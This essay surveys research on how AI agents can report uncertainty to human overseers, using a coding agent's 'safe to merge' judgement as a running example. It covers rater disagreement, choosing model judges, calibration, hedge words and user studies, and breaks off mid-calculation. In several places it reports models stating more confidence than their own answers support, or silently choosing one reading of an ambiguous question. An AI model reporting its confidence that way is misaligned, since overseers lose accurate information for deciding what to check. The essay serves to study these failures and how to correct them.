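Suppose ten engineers judge the payment-page change and seven call it safe. The other three may not have seen the latest test results, may have taken "safe" to mean secure against attackers, or may think a single misleading error message makes a change unsafe.

The engineers could settle a disagreement about the facts by looking at the test results, and one about meaning by making the question clearer. But if they disagree only about how bad a flaw must be before a change stops being safe, they have nothing left to find out, and somebody has to choose the threshold.

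*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of raters deciding whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may take "Cheesehead" as an affectionate name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team, while a Dutch rater may know it as a slur from the Second World War. Both "yes" and "no" are reasonable, so a test that accepts only one will mark some reasonable answers wrong and underestimate the model.

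Li and colleagues found that raters' traits alone explained only about 2% of the variation in harm ratings, compared with 27% for the content of the requests. People who had seen more abuse online gave higher ratings, and more educated people gave lower ones.

An overseer can't easily tell from a model's doubt which of these problems a question has. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) points out that a model can be unsure about a perfectly clear question because the question is too hard for it. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that models often settled arbitrarily on one reading of an ambiguous question and answered confidently, so repeated samples agreed and uncertainty scores came out low. In some models, asking for a stated confidence revealed the ambiguity better. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that uncertainty scores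 predicted errors better when the predictor also had information about whether each question was ambiguous.

### How forced choice picks the wrong judge

Developers increasingly use language models instead of people as judges to rate the output of other models. They usually choose a judge by checking how well its ratings agree with human ones. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compared forced choice, in which human raters must pick a single answer, with letting them mark every answer they consider reasonable. It found that the check can favour the wrong judge when raters are limited to forced choice.

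An example shows how the error arises. A company wants to remove any comment that at least half of its raters think could reasonably be called toxic. Ten people rate a borderline comment, and two candidate judges rate it ten times each. The table shows how many ratings in each set of ten fall into each group.

| Rater | Only "toxic" is reasonable | Only "not toxic" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Picks "toxic" if forced | Marks "toxic" as reasonable |
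|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Judge A | 3 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Judge B | 4 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Judge A's ratings of which answers are reasonable match people's exactly. But when it has to choose one, it always turns "both" into "toxic", whereas two of the three people who think both answers reasonable choose "not toxic". Judge B never rates both answers reasonable, but its forced choices match the human ones exactly.

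Suppose the company tests the judges on 100 comments, of which 20 are like this one and 80 are so clear that everyone agrees. Under forced choice, Judge B matches the human majority on all 100 comments and Judge A on only 80, so the company picks Judge B. The company then asks Judge B to mark every reasonable answer and uses its rule to decide which comments to remove. Judge B leaves up all 20 borderline comments, although the company's raters would have removed them and Judge A would have made the right decision every time.

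Collecting more forced choices wouldn't reveal the mistake, because people and Judge B make the same forced choices despite holding different views. Guerdan and colleagues prove that infinitely many patterns of opinion fit the same forced choices unless the instructions tell raters what to do when several answers seem reasonable.

Researchers tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks, covering properties such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. They considered using the ratings to filter out bad content and to estimate how common a property is. Standard validation picked judges that performed up to 31% worse than those picked by the researchers' method, which uses every answer a rater considers reasonable.

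In an earlier version of the study, with eight judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on toxic comments under forced choice, and Mistral Small ranked seventh. When the researchers counted every reasonable answer, Mistral Small came first, and Claude's filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with human ones. On another task, choosing the wrong judge added 28 percentage points to the error in estimating the share of fluent summaries.

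These figures rely partly on simulation, because the human ratings in the 11 tasks were all forced choices. The researchers had the models answer both by forced choice and by marking every reasonable answer, then measured how often a model that chose the negative answer also marked the positive one as reasonable. In the example above, this rate is one third for people, since two of the six who chose "not toxic" also thought "toxic" reasonable. For fluency, the models' rates ran from 0.10 to 0.53. The researchers then repeated the analysis using different assumed human rates within the range found for models.

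When the assumed human rate was below about 0.2 to 0.3, the best forced-choice method did almost as well as the paper's own method. That forced-choice method compares the judge's whole split of answers with the human split, not just the majorities. The 31% is therefore a worst case, and nobody has measured how often the human raters in these tasks thought both answers reasonable. A developer can measure this by having raters answer some items in both formats, and in the simulations 100 items were enough to correct most of the error. The judges tested are also old, but a more capable judge could still fail the standard check, as Judge A does despite understanding the comments perfectly.

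### When the experts split two to one

Disagreement among raters also makes it hard to check a model's confidence reports. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) tested three small models on conversations in which school students explained their mathematical reasoning to a chatbot on Khan Academy, an online learning service. For each of 2,100 decisions, the models judged whether the student had met a criterion and gave a probability that they were right. Three human experts had judged the same conversations, and Burleigh counted the majority's answer as correct. The experts were unanimous on 1,887 decisions and split two to one on 213.

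| Model | Experts | Average confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Unanimous | 0.909 | 0.051 | 0.876 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Split | 0.833 | 0.209 | 0.620 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | Unanimous | 0.824 | 0.094 | 0.778 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | Split | 0.769 | 0.180 | 0.595 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Unanimous | 0.994 | 0.066 | 0.720 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Split | 0.980 | 0.374 | 0.512 |

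All three models did much worse, and were less confident, on the decisions that split the experts. Burleigh suggests that this doubt was at least partly appropriate, because the majority of a divided panel is an imperfect guide to the right answer. Haiku was also less confident about decisions that took the experts longer, although Burleigh notes that something simpler, such as the length of the conversation, could explain both.

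However, justified doubt can't explain all of Haiku's error. Haiku's average confidence was 0.833, so if it had erred only by being too cautious, its calibration error could have been at most 0.167, even if it had been right every time. Its error was 0.209, so it must have been too confident about some of the split decisions.

Even a perfect forecaster would look overconfident when a panel of experts splits. Suppose 80% of all experts would say that a student met the criterion, and a model knows this. The majority of three randomly chosen experts will say so 89.6% of the time, so the model correctly reports about 0.90. But the majority says so in only 80% of split panels and in 98.5% of unanimous ones, so the model looks overconfident by 0.10 on the split panels and underconfident by 0.09 on the unanimous ones. The model can't avoid this, because it has to report before knowing how the three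 experts will vote.

Some of the rise from 0.051 to 0.209 therefore comes from sorting the decisions by how the experts voted. Some may also come from chance, which has more effect on 213 decisions than on 1,887. AUROC also gets worse, because in every split decision a single expert's vote determined which answer counted as right.

But all three models were scored against the same labels, and Gemini's error on the split decisions was about twice GPT's. Gemini used only three different confidence values in the whole test and averaged 0.98 even when the experts disagreed, so it was plainly miscalibrated. Haiku's result is more mixed. Burleigh also had a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, judge the 139 decisions on which Haiku's confidence was below 0.77. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement with the experts' majority was 0.21 for Haiku and 0.47 for Opus. So a better judge could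 settle some of the decisions on which Haiku had low confidence, but far from all of them.

With a large panel, an honest report can look too cautious instead. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) used ChaosNLI, a collection in which 100 people judged whether one text follows from another. It considered an ideal model that reports the exact share of people who chose each answer. The model's top answer always matches the majority, so it is right 100% of the time, but its average confidence is only 0.75. Its calibration error is therefore 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, a real language model much older than today's. A standard correction, which makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme, cut RoBERTa's calibration error to 0.03, but it reduced the average distance between the model's probabilities and people's votes only from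 0.26 to 0.22.

An overseer who asks for the probability that a judgement is correct has to say what would make it correct. If 60% of engineers would call a change safe, the probability that one randomly chosen engineer will call it safe is 0.60. The probability that a majority of a randomly chosen panel will call it safe is about 0.65 for a panel of three and 0.98 for a panel of 101.

### Four reports on "safe to merge"

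Suppose the only known flaw in the payment-page change is the misleading error message, and 70% of the company's engineers, knowing this, would call the change safe. An agent asked whether the change is safe to merge could respond in four ways.

| Response | What the agent might report |
|---|---|
| Sharpen the question | "There is a 0.99 probability of no outage this month." |
| Forecast the ratings | "About 70% of your engineers would call it safe." |
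| Report a degree of truth | "It is safe to degree 0.7." |
| Make the claim less specific | "Customers will still be able to pay." |

Making the question more precise restores the advantages of a single probability, but the overseer no longer learns about whatever the new question leaves out, which here is the misleading message. Guerdan and colleagues' 2024 paper has a similar example, in which raters must call a comment derogatory whenever it contains a word from a fixed list. Every rater will give the same answer, but if the list is poor, that answer won't show whether the comment is derogatory.

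In their 2025 paper, Guerdan and colleagues recommend the milder remedy of adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. This keeps borderline cases visible but doesn't show how bad the flaw is. With either remedy, someone has to notice that the question needs to be more precise. An agent that silently picks one reading won't point this out, but the betting prices that Yang and colleagues collected from models could help detect imprecise questions.

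Forecasting the ratings keeps the original question and lets the developer score the forecast against a survey of engineers. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) takes this approach to model judges, calibrating them to the spread of human preferences instead of to one correct label.

Current models still make large errors when predicting how people will divide on a question. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, had GPT-5.6 Terra predict how the 100 raters had divided on each of 3,113 items from ChaosNLI. The gap between its forecasts and the actual split was about three times the gap between one half of the raters and the other. Yet its average confidence in the forecasts was above 90 out of 100.

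Lail also had the model forecast rolls of three-sided dice from written descriptions. The model's average confidence was 91 when it had no information about a die. Its confidence fell to 0.4 when the description said only that the die was weighted, although its forecasts were about as accurate as before. An overseer should check an agent's confidence in its own forecast before relying on it.

Lail's alternative is to learn from past ratings how much a model's forecast is worth. On ChaosNLI, each forecast was worth about five real ratings. If the coding agent's forecasts were worth the same, and only two of the first five engineers called the change safe, the estimate would fall from 70% to

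(5 × 0.7 + 2) / (5 + 5) = 55%

More ratings would make this estimate firmer, but they wouldn't make the engineers agree. Lail therefore recommends collecting ratings where the model's estimate of how people would divide is least certain, not where people are most divided. On ChaosNLI, this removed 83% more error than choosing items by total uncertainty, for the same number of ratings. Choosing the items with the fewest ratings worked just as well.

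A forecast that 70% of engineers would call the change safe doesn't include their reasons. The other 30% might be quibbling over wording, or they might be the only ones to have noticed a security hole. Small surveys can also hide the disagreement. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) cautions that the split among a few raters may differ from the split in the whole population. With a 70/30 split, three randomly chosen engineers would all agree 37% of the time.

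A degree of truth describes the change itself, so it suits a flaw that everyone knows about. But even if claims can be partly true, a single degree doesn't show how much people disagree. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which compares model judges' scores with workers' ratings, warns that a score calibrated to the average rating doesn't give the probability that a rating will be 7 or more. Suppose every engineer rates one change 7 out of 10 for safety, while half rate another change 10 and the rest rate it 4. Both changes average 7, so an agent that predicts average ratings would report 0.7 for each. With a cut-off of 7, however, every engineer would pass the first change and only half would pass the second.

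Models may also be reluctant to treat a claim as anything but true or false. If eight of ten tests passed, many English speakers would hesitate to call either "the tests passed" or "the tests didn't pass" true. *Neither True nor False* (2026) tested open-weight models on pairs of sentences like these. The models almost never judged both sentences to be neither true nor false, even though they understood them well enough to paraphrase the positive one with "all" and the negative one with "none". The study didn't ask for degrees of truth, so a model might do better with a numerical scale. But an overseer who receives only 0s and 1s for "safe" shouldn't conclude that there were no borderline cases.

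### Retreating to a safer claim

People who are unsure of a date often give the year instead. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, have a language model do something similar. Their method puts a prediction set, which is a list of candidate answers built to contain the right one at a chosen rate, into words:

1. The model answers the same question 100 times, and a program groups answers with the same meaning.
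2. The program starts with the most common answer and adds others in order of similarity. If the most common date for Brexit is 2020, it adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often.
3. At each stage, a larger model writes a claim that covers all the answers included so far and excludes the rest.
4. The researchers use questions with known answers to find how many of the 100 answers a claim must cover to be right as often as they require.

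The last step guarantees a level of accuracy across similar questions, but not the accuracy of any particular claim. Jiang and colleagues tested it with Llama-3-8B on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that are hard even for much larger models. Accuracy rose as the claims became vaguer, and on new questions it stayed within the guaranteed range. When asked where the singer Pepi Litman was born, the model most often answered Kiev, which was wrong. The vaguer answer "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine" was also wrong, but the still vaguer "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine" was right.

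The method can also produce claims that are safe but useless. A version of the model trained to rewrite claims changed Miguel Díaz's date of birth from "May 8, 1994" to "a day that is not a typical or common birthdate" when it had to be confident. The accuracy test didn't penalize vagueness, so a claim that covered every possible answer would have scored perfectly, as the range from 0 to 1 did under the simplest score for ranges.

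For the payment page, the agent might replace "safe to merge" with the weaker claim "customers will still be able to pay", and then with "the change affects only the payment page". The overseer gets a claim that is very likely to be true, but doesn't learn how probable the original claim is or what the agent left out. The new claim may also not help the overseer decide whether to merge, because a change that affects only the payment page can still do serious damage.

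The guarantee also requires questions with known answers, so it can apply when the agent is missing facts but not when a case is borderline. If engineers disagree about which past changes were safe, nobody can calculate how often the agent's claims about safety were right. The agent can still look for a claim that is true however strictly the overseer defines "safe". Strict and lenient engineers would both accept "customers can pay, but a few will see the wrong error message", and the overseer can then decide whether the change is safe enough to merge.

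## How people respond to each form of report

An honest report is useful only if the person reading it understands it and acts on it. Experiments with people have mostly measured whether a report changes how much they trust a model, and whether it helps them tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. A report can change people's trust without helping them tell the difference. If it only makes them warier, they will reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

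Whether general wariness pays depends on how good the model is. Suppose the model is right on a share q of yes-or-no questions, and a report lowers people's acceptance of its right answers by a percentage points and of its wrong answers by b. Anyone who rejects a wrong answer is left with the right one, so their accuracy changes by

(1 − q)b − qa

If a report makes people 10 percentage points less likely to accept any answer, right or wrong, their accuracy rises by 6 points when the model is right 20% of the time, stays the same when it is right half the time, and falls by 8 points when it is right 90% of the time.

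### Hedges and the answers they are attached to

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) found in *I'm Not Sure, But…* that hedges made people more accurate. They gave 404 American crowdworkers eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers attributed to an invented search engine. These answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and four of the eight were right. In one group, half the answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, half opened with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but". Everyone could also search the web.

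| Group | Agreed with the AI | Right overall | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges reduced agreement and raised overall accuracy by statistically significant amounts, but the effects of impersonal hedges could have been chance. Trust changed less consistently. People who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system again (2.91 on a five-point scale, against 3.25 for plain answers) but rated it about as competent and honest as the others did.

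The researchers attached the hedges to answers at random, so the hedges carried no information. The gain probably came from extra checking. People in the first-person group said they searched the web for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones. They also did better than the plain-answer group on wrong answers that had no hedge (43.6% against 33.0%). Seeing some hedges seems to have made them more careful with all the answers.

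This kind of care can make people less accurate overall when the model is usually right. Within the first-person group, a hedge lowered people's accuracy by about 4 points when the AI was right and raised it by about 8 points when the AI was wrong. If the same effects held for other models, hedges placed at random would do more harm than good once a model was right more than about 70% of the time. A coding agent whose changes are mostly fine would be well above that threshold, though the threshold is a rough estimate based on an exploratory analysis of eight questions.

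Hedges should help more if they are attached to wrong answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested this with 210 people in Britain. Participants read recorded exchanges in which a person described a puzzle piece and GPT-4.1 picked one from 24 similar pieces. They took the role of the person giving instructions, who normally couldn't see which piece the model had placed. After each message from the model, they estimated how likely the piece was to be right and said whether they would accept the move. The model had picked the right piece 36% of the time.

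Each participant saw one of five versions of the exchange. Some versions added a precise description of the piece the model had placed. Two of these also added hedges, worded the same but placed on different moves. In one, the researchers used their knowledge of the right piece to hedge about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. In the other, a hedge appeared whenever the model's stated probabilities were spread widely over the pieces.

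| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Message and description | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Message, description and hedges on wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Message, description and hedges from the model's own doubt | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

With the original messages, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones at all. Well-placed hedges helped them about as much as seeing the board did. Hedges based on the model's own doubt gave no reliable improvement over the description alone, and the gap between acceptance rates for right and wrong moves was smaller. This was because the model's doubt barely helped identify wrong moves. Of the 42 moves hedged on this basis, 29 (69%) were wrong, compared with about 64% of all the moves. When one of these hedges fell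 on a right move, acceptance dropped from 87% to 49%.

How confident the model sounded was a poor predictor of how well people judged its moves. Participants rated its apparent confidence at 58.5 out of 100 with the well-placed hedges and 56.6 with the others, but only the well-placed hedges helped. The plain description left apparent confidence unchanged at about 86, yet it cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points, because people could compare the piece the model named with the piece they had asked for. A coding agent that writes "I changed how refunds are rounded" similarly lets its overseer compare the change with the request.

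The participants judged recordings, so their choices did not affect a real task, and the recorded model is old. Poelitz and colleagues also had GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 make the same choices, but these models' stated doubt was only slightly better at identifying wrong moves, with AUROCs of at most 0.66. All three models stated more doubt when instructions were vague. When several pieces looked alike, they made many more errors but stated hardly any more doubt, because they confidently chose the wrong piece.

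### One score for the whole answer

Most people say they want a model to tell them how confident it is. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users (Warren, Eser and colleagues, *When Should I Trust This?*, 2026), 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure of its medical advice. Yet asking for a confidence level was among the least common ways they checked its answers. They more often searched online or looked at its sources.

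The researchers then showed 5,151 people a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question about snake plant care, simple physics, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were wrong. In one, the chatbot advised watering the plant every day, and in another it gave five times the right starting dose. Each group saw the answer with a label of high or low confidence, a figure of 85% or 30%, a list of sources, sources with a matching phrase, or nothing added.

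These reports barely changed how accurate people thought the answers were. On a five-point scale, they rated answers marked high confidence at 3.77 and those marked low confidence at 3.62. Ratings of right and wrong answers differed by about the same amount. Answers with a percentage got slightly lower trust ratings than answers with a label, though most people interviewed for the same study preferred percentages. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the form of the report no longer affected their trust, while correctness had a very large effect. Trust also fell further after a high-confidence report than after a low-confidence one.

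Warren and colleagues asked people for impressions, not decisions, so their experiment can't show whether a score helps someone catch errors. They also showed each person a single answer, whereas an overseer sees many reports from the same agent and learns how often they are right. Poelitz and colleagues recount a 2022 finding by Amy Rechkemmer and Ming Yin that a system's observed accuracy affected people's acceptance of its answers more than its stated confidence did. They also describe a 2020 experiment by Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones but didn't make better decisions, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI.

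The interviews suggest that the effects are also weak because people disagree about what the number means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users aged 16 to 29. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer, so she didn't need to. Several switched between meanings during a single interview.

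The second of these readings treats the number as something close to a degree of truth. Someone who thinks "85%" means that 85% of the answer is accurate will expect a mostly good answer with a few small mistakes, and may not consider that the whole answer could be wrong. An overseer who read "safe to merge: 0.7" this way would look for minor flaws to fix, when the number meant a 30% chance of an incident. Eight interviews are too few to show how common this mistake is, but a label such as "chance that this change causes no incident" would make it less likely.

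### A score for each step or each word

A single score for a long answer can hide which of its claims are solid and which are doubtful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared reports at three levels of detail with no report. The study gave 192 Americans, in four groups of 48, eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were correct. One group saw no report. The second saw a bar with a single score for the whole answer. The third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The fourth saw the answer with each word shaded red, and the shading was darker for words to which the model had assigned a lower probability.

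People who saw word-level highlighting agreed with the model 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% in the group without scores. Agreement rose from 82.7% to 88.6% when the model was right and from 51.7% to 57.3% when it was wrong. Since the model was right half the time, the two increases cancelled out in their effect on accuracy. With a model that was right 90% of the time, the same increases would have raised accuracy by almost 5 points, but only because people agreed with it more.

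Step-level scores left agreement unchanged but reduced outside checking. The share of questions on which people clicked a link in the answer fell from 56% to 32%, and the share on which they searched the web fell from 34% to 25%. One participant explained that the tool already seemed to summarise all the key information. Yet these people were less confident in their own final answers, as were those who saw a single score.

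None of the displays improved accuracy, which was 65.7% without scores, 64.8% with word-level highlighting, 64.6% with step-level scores and 61.7% with a single score. These differences could easily be chance. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the model's overconfidence and the difficulty of the questions may explain the result. The experiment can't separate the effect of the level of detail from the effects of how the scores were produced and presented. The highlighting came from token probabilities, while the other scores came from asking the model. A diagram of arguments also gives people more to read than a bar does, and may discourage checking even without any scores.

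### Words, numbers and ranges

A verbal hedge is an informal range. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, uses "likely" for any probability from 66% to 100%. Many of Ellsberg's subjects disliked the unknown odds of his urn, and people may also dislike a word that leaves the odds vague.

Bodenberger and Thommes (2025), in *Words or Numbers?*, tested this with 200 people in Britain, adapting economist Yoram Halevy's extension of Ellsberg's experiment. Participants drew lottery tickets worth either 200 pence or nothing. For each ticket, 51 of them saw the chance of winning as a percentage and 149 saw it as an IPCC phrase. They then named the lowest price they would accept for the ticket. A computer made a random offer of up to 200 pence and bought the ticket if the offer was above that price. Someone who values a ticket at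 150 pence does best to ask for 150, because asking for more could mean missing an offer of 160, and asking for less could mean selling at 140.

| Phrase | Chance of winning | Average value of ticket | Price with number | Price with phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally unlikely | 1% | 2 | 75 | 76 |
| Unlikely | 25% | 50 | 98 | 89 |
| About as likely as not | 50% | 100 | 120 | 109 |
| Likely | 75% | 150 | 154 | 140 |
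| Virtually certain | 99% | 198 | 173 | 163 |

People seem to value a prospect less when its chances are described in words, even if their best guess at the number is right. The researchers tested whether people had asked less for a "likely" ticket because they took the word to mean less than 75%. They repeated the comparison using only people who had translated each phrase into roughly the intended number, and adjusted for age and sex. The gap in asking price was still 14 pence for the 50% ticket and 23 pence for the 75% ticket. Both differences were statistically significant, but those at the other three levels were not.

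Bodenberger and Thommes conclude that managers should use numbers, because words lead to less rational choices. Their results support this only for the 75% ticket, where the phrase moved prices further from the ticket's average value, whereas it moved them closer for the 50% ticket. The prices are also a noisy measure of what people believe, since participants in both groups asked about 75 pence for a ticket with a 1% chance of winning.

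Experiments with numerical ranges have had similar results. Lex Borghans and colleagues found in 2009 that people asked a lower price to sell a bet as the range of possible probabilities widened, according to Bodenberger and Thommes. Martin Kocher and colleagues found in 2018 that this dislike of unknown odds may appear only when people stand to gain something and the chances are moderate or high. An overseer may therefore be more reluctant to accept a change marked "0.6 to 0.9" than one marked "0.75", even if they haven't chosen maximin or any other rule for ranges.

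A range can also make a word clearer. In 2012 and 2014, David Budescu and colleagues published studies in which they showed readers numerical ranges next to the probability phrases from IPCC climate reports. The ranges brought readers' understanding closer to what the IPCC meant. A coding agent could do the same by writing "likely (70% to 90%)".

These studies used lotteries and climate reports. Kim, Poelitz, Villavicencio, Warren and their colleagues ran experiments on AI answers, but none of their participants saw a range of probability or a number presented as a degree of truth. Their experiments therefore can't show whether an overseer would take "0.45 to 0.95" from a coding agent as a reason to investigate, a sign that the agent is incompetent, or roughly 0.7.

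### What "likely" means to people and to models

If an agent reports in words, its overseer has to guess what probability they mean, and people's guesses vary widely. The participants who priced lottery tickets took "likely" to mean 69% on average, but individual answers ranged from 25% to 100%. They also read extreme phrases as less extreme than the IPCC does. On average, they took "virtually certain" to mean 92%, while the IPCC uses it for 99% or more, and "exceptionally unlikely" to mean 10%, while the IPCC uses it for 1% or less. An overseer with a threshold of 0.9 for the payment page might therefore order a review of a change that the agent called virtually certain to be safe.

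Language models interpret words for probability much as people do. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to give each of 11 expressions a number from 0 to 100, ten times, and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and agreed with them almost exactly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the other expressions, the models' numbers were generally higher. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 and people at about 37. People's average for this word combines different readings, since some take it to mean almost no chance and others about an even chance.

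If an agent uses words like "unlikely" for higher probabilities than its overseer does, the overseer will underestimate the risks it describes. Suppose an agent uses "very unlikely" for a 12% chance of an outage and the overseer understands it as 8%. If the overseer skips review when the probability of no outage is at least 0.9, they will merge a change that needed a review. The same mismatch makes good news sound less probable than the agent meant. There were weak signs that the gap was larger for negative words, but the difference averaged only about 2 points and could be chance.

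Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model used words for probability consistently. They gave it a number, asked for a matching word, then asked separately what number that word meant. On average, the second number differed from the first by 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 15 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Four small models missed by more than 25 points, which is worse than answering "50" every time. One of these, GPT-5.4 nano, sometimes reversed the scale when asked to explain itself and once said "impossible" meant a 90% chance. If a company used a small model to summarise a larger agent's reports, the summaries could lose most of the meaning of the agent's hedges.

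### Whether hedges match the model's own confidence

Even if a model and its overseer agree on what "probably" means, the model may not use the word when it has that level of confidence. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, tested this on 16 models and ten sets of questions. For each claim in an answer, they measured the model's internal confidence as the share of 20 further answers that were consistent with the claim. A second model scored how decisive the claim's wording sounded, from 0 to 1. An answer's faithfulness is 1 minus the average gap between decisiveness and confidence. If an answer makes one claim with decisiveness 1 and confidence 0.9, and another with decisiveness 0.9 and confidence 0.4, the gaps are 0.1 and 0.5 and its faithfulness is 0.7.

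The models largely failed this test, usually by sounding surer than their repeated answers justified. Asking them to express uncertainty helped only a little. Longer instructions, which told the models to reflect on their own confidence before choosing their words, improved faithfulness by up to 61%. Some methods for matching confidence to accuracy reduced faithfulness. The two aims can conflict because a model that gives the same wrong answer 20 times has high internal confidence, so a faithful report would state that wrong answer with high confidence.

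Liu and colleagues tested hedges by how they sound to people. A model might instead use "perhaps" consistently but with its own meaning, which an overseer could then learn. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for this consistency in 13 models and 11 sets of questions. For each hedge, they averaged the model's internal confidence over all the sentences that used it, then tested how well that average predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with the same hedge.

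Within one set of questions, the predictions were fairly good, with an average error of 0.11 for GPT-5. When the researchers applied the averages from one set to another, the error rose to 0.26. An overseer who had learned what GPT-5's "I think" meant on one kind of task would often be badly wrong about it on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro looked steadier, with errors of 0.08 and 0.12, but its hedges differed little in the confidence behind them, which makes them easy to predict but gives an overseer little information.

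In most of the models, hedges ranked by how much doubt they expressed kept roughly the same order from task to task. Much of this consistency came from counting "no hedge" as a hedge. Leaving out unhedged sentences lowered the correlation between rankings from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. An overseer can learn something from whether such a model hedged at all, but should be slow to act on the difference between "probably" and "I believe".

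Asking for a number may bring out finer differences in confidence. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, had crowdworkers rate the confidence expressed by 10,000 hedged sentences, then trained a small program to predict such ratings. They used it to score GPT-5-mini's hedges on PopQA, a set of factual questions. When the model was told to hedge if unsure, its hedges had an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.79 for percentages it gave on request. But the hedges were better calibrated, with an error of 0.23 against 0.33. In the comparison on MMLU-Pro by Tao, Dong and colleagues, hedges did best on both measures, so the better form seems to depend on the questions and on how researchers turn the words into numbers.

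## Which report leads to better deferral decisions

Better calibration or a higher AUROC helps an overseer only if it leads to better decisions about what to accept and what to check. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons not to compare forms of report by counting how many decisions turned out right. First, a doctor who suspects melanoma because a skin mark looks most like melanoma has reasoned well, even if the patient turns out to have psoriasis. Second, because missing a melanoma wastes valuable time, the doctor may be right to test for it even when psoriasis is more likely.

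Hullman and colleagues instead ask how much a report could lower the average loss of an ideal decision-maker, who knows how often each possible report occurs with each outcome. Suppose 92% of an agent's changes to a payment page are safe, accepting a bad change means a loss of 20, and a full review means a loss of 2. Without any report, the best policy is to accept every change, for an average loss of 1.6. Now suppose the agent correctly gives half the changes a 0.99 probability of being safe and the other half 0.85. The overseer can accept those at 0.99, for an average loss of 0.2, and send those at 0.85 to review, for a loss of 2 each. The average loss across all changes falls to 1.1, so the reports can reduce it by up to 0.5 per change.

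### When one probability is enough

An agent might give two changes, A and B, the same 0.92 probability of being safe. Learning more about A would move that probability to 0.90 or 0.94, with equal chances. Learning more about B would have a 0.2 chance of lowering it to 0.60 and a 0.8 chance of raising it to 1.00.

An overseer who can only accept a change or order a full review doesn't need to know about this difference. The average costs of accepting are

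A: 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.6

B: 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 0 = 1.6

The expected loss from accepting a change is proportional to the probability of an incident, so possible revisions to that probability average out. A full review carries a loss of 2 and resolves the uncertainty about either change. The overseer should accept both changes, since the probability of no incident is 0.92, above the threshold of 0.9.

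Hullman and colleagues argue that a calibrated probability is as useful as being told the best action, for someone who wants the lowest average loss and has no relevant information that the model lacks. They add that such a person might as well automate the decision using that probability. Studies going back to the 1950s have found that experts tend to do worse than statistical models with the same information. A company may still want a human to make the final decision because of legal liability.

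The probability doesn't have to be perfectly calibrated either. With these costs, an overseer who takes the reports at face value loses at most 20 times the calibration error per change, or 0.6 for an error of 0.03. The real loss is usually much smaller, because an error does harm only when it puts the reported probability on the wrong side of 0.9.

### The value of a quick check

Most overseers have more than two options. Suppose they can run last week's payments through the new code for 0.3. This quick check gives them the better-informed probability, though it doesn't prove that a change is safe. They can then accept the change or order a full review.

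For A, the check shows 0.94 half the time, and accepting then costs 1.2. The rest of the time it shows 0.90, where accepting and reviewing both cost 2. For B, it shows 0.60 a fifth of the time, and the overseer then pays 2 for a review instead of risking an average loss of 8. Otherwise the change is certainly safe. The average costs of checking first are

A: 0.3 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.9

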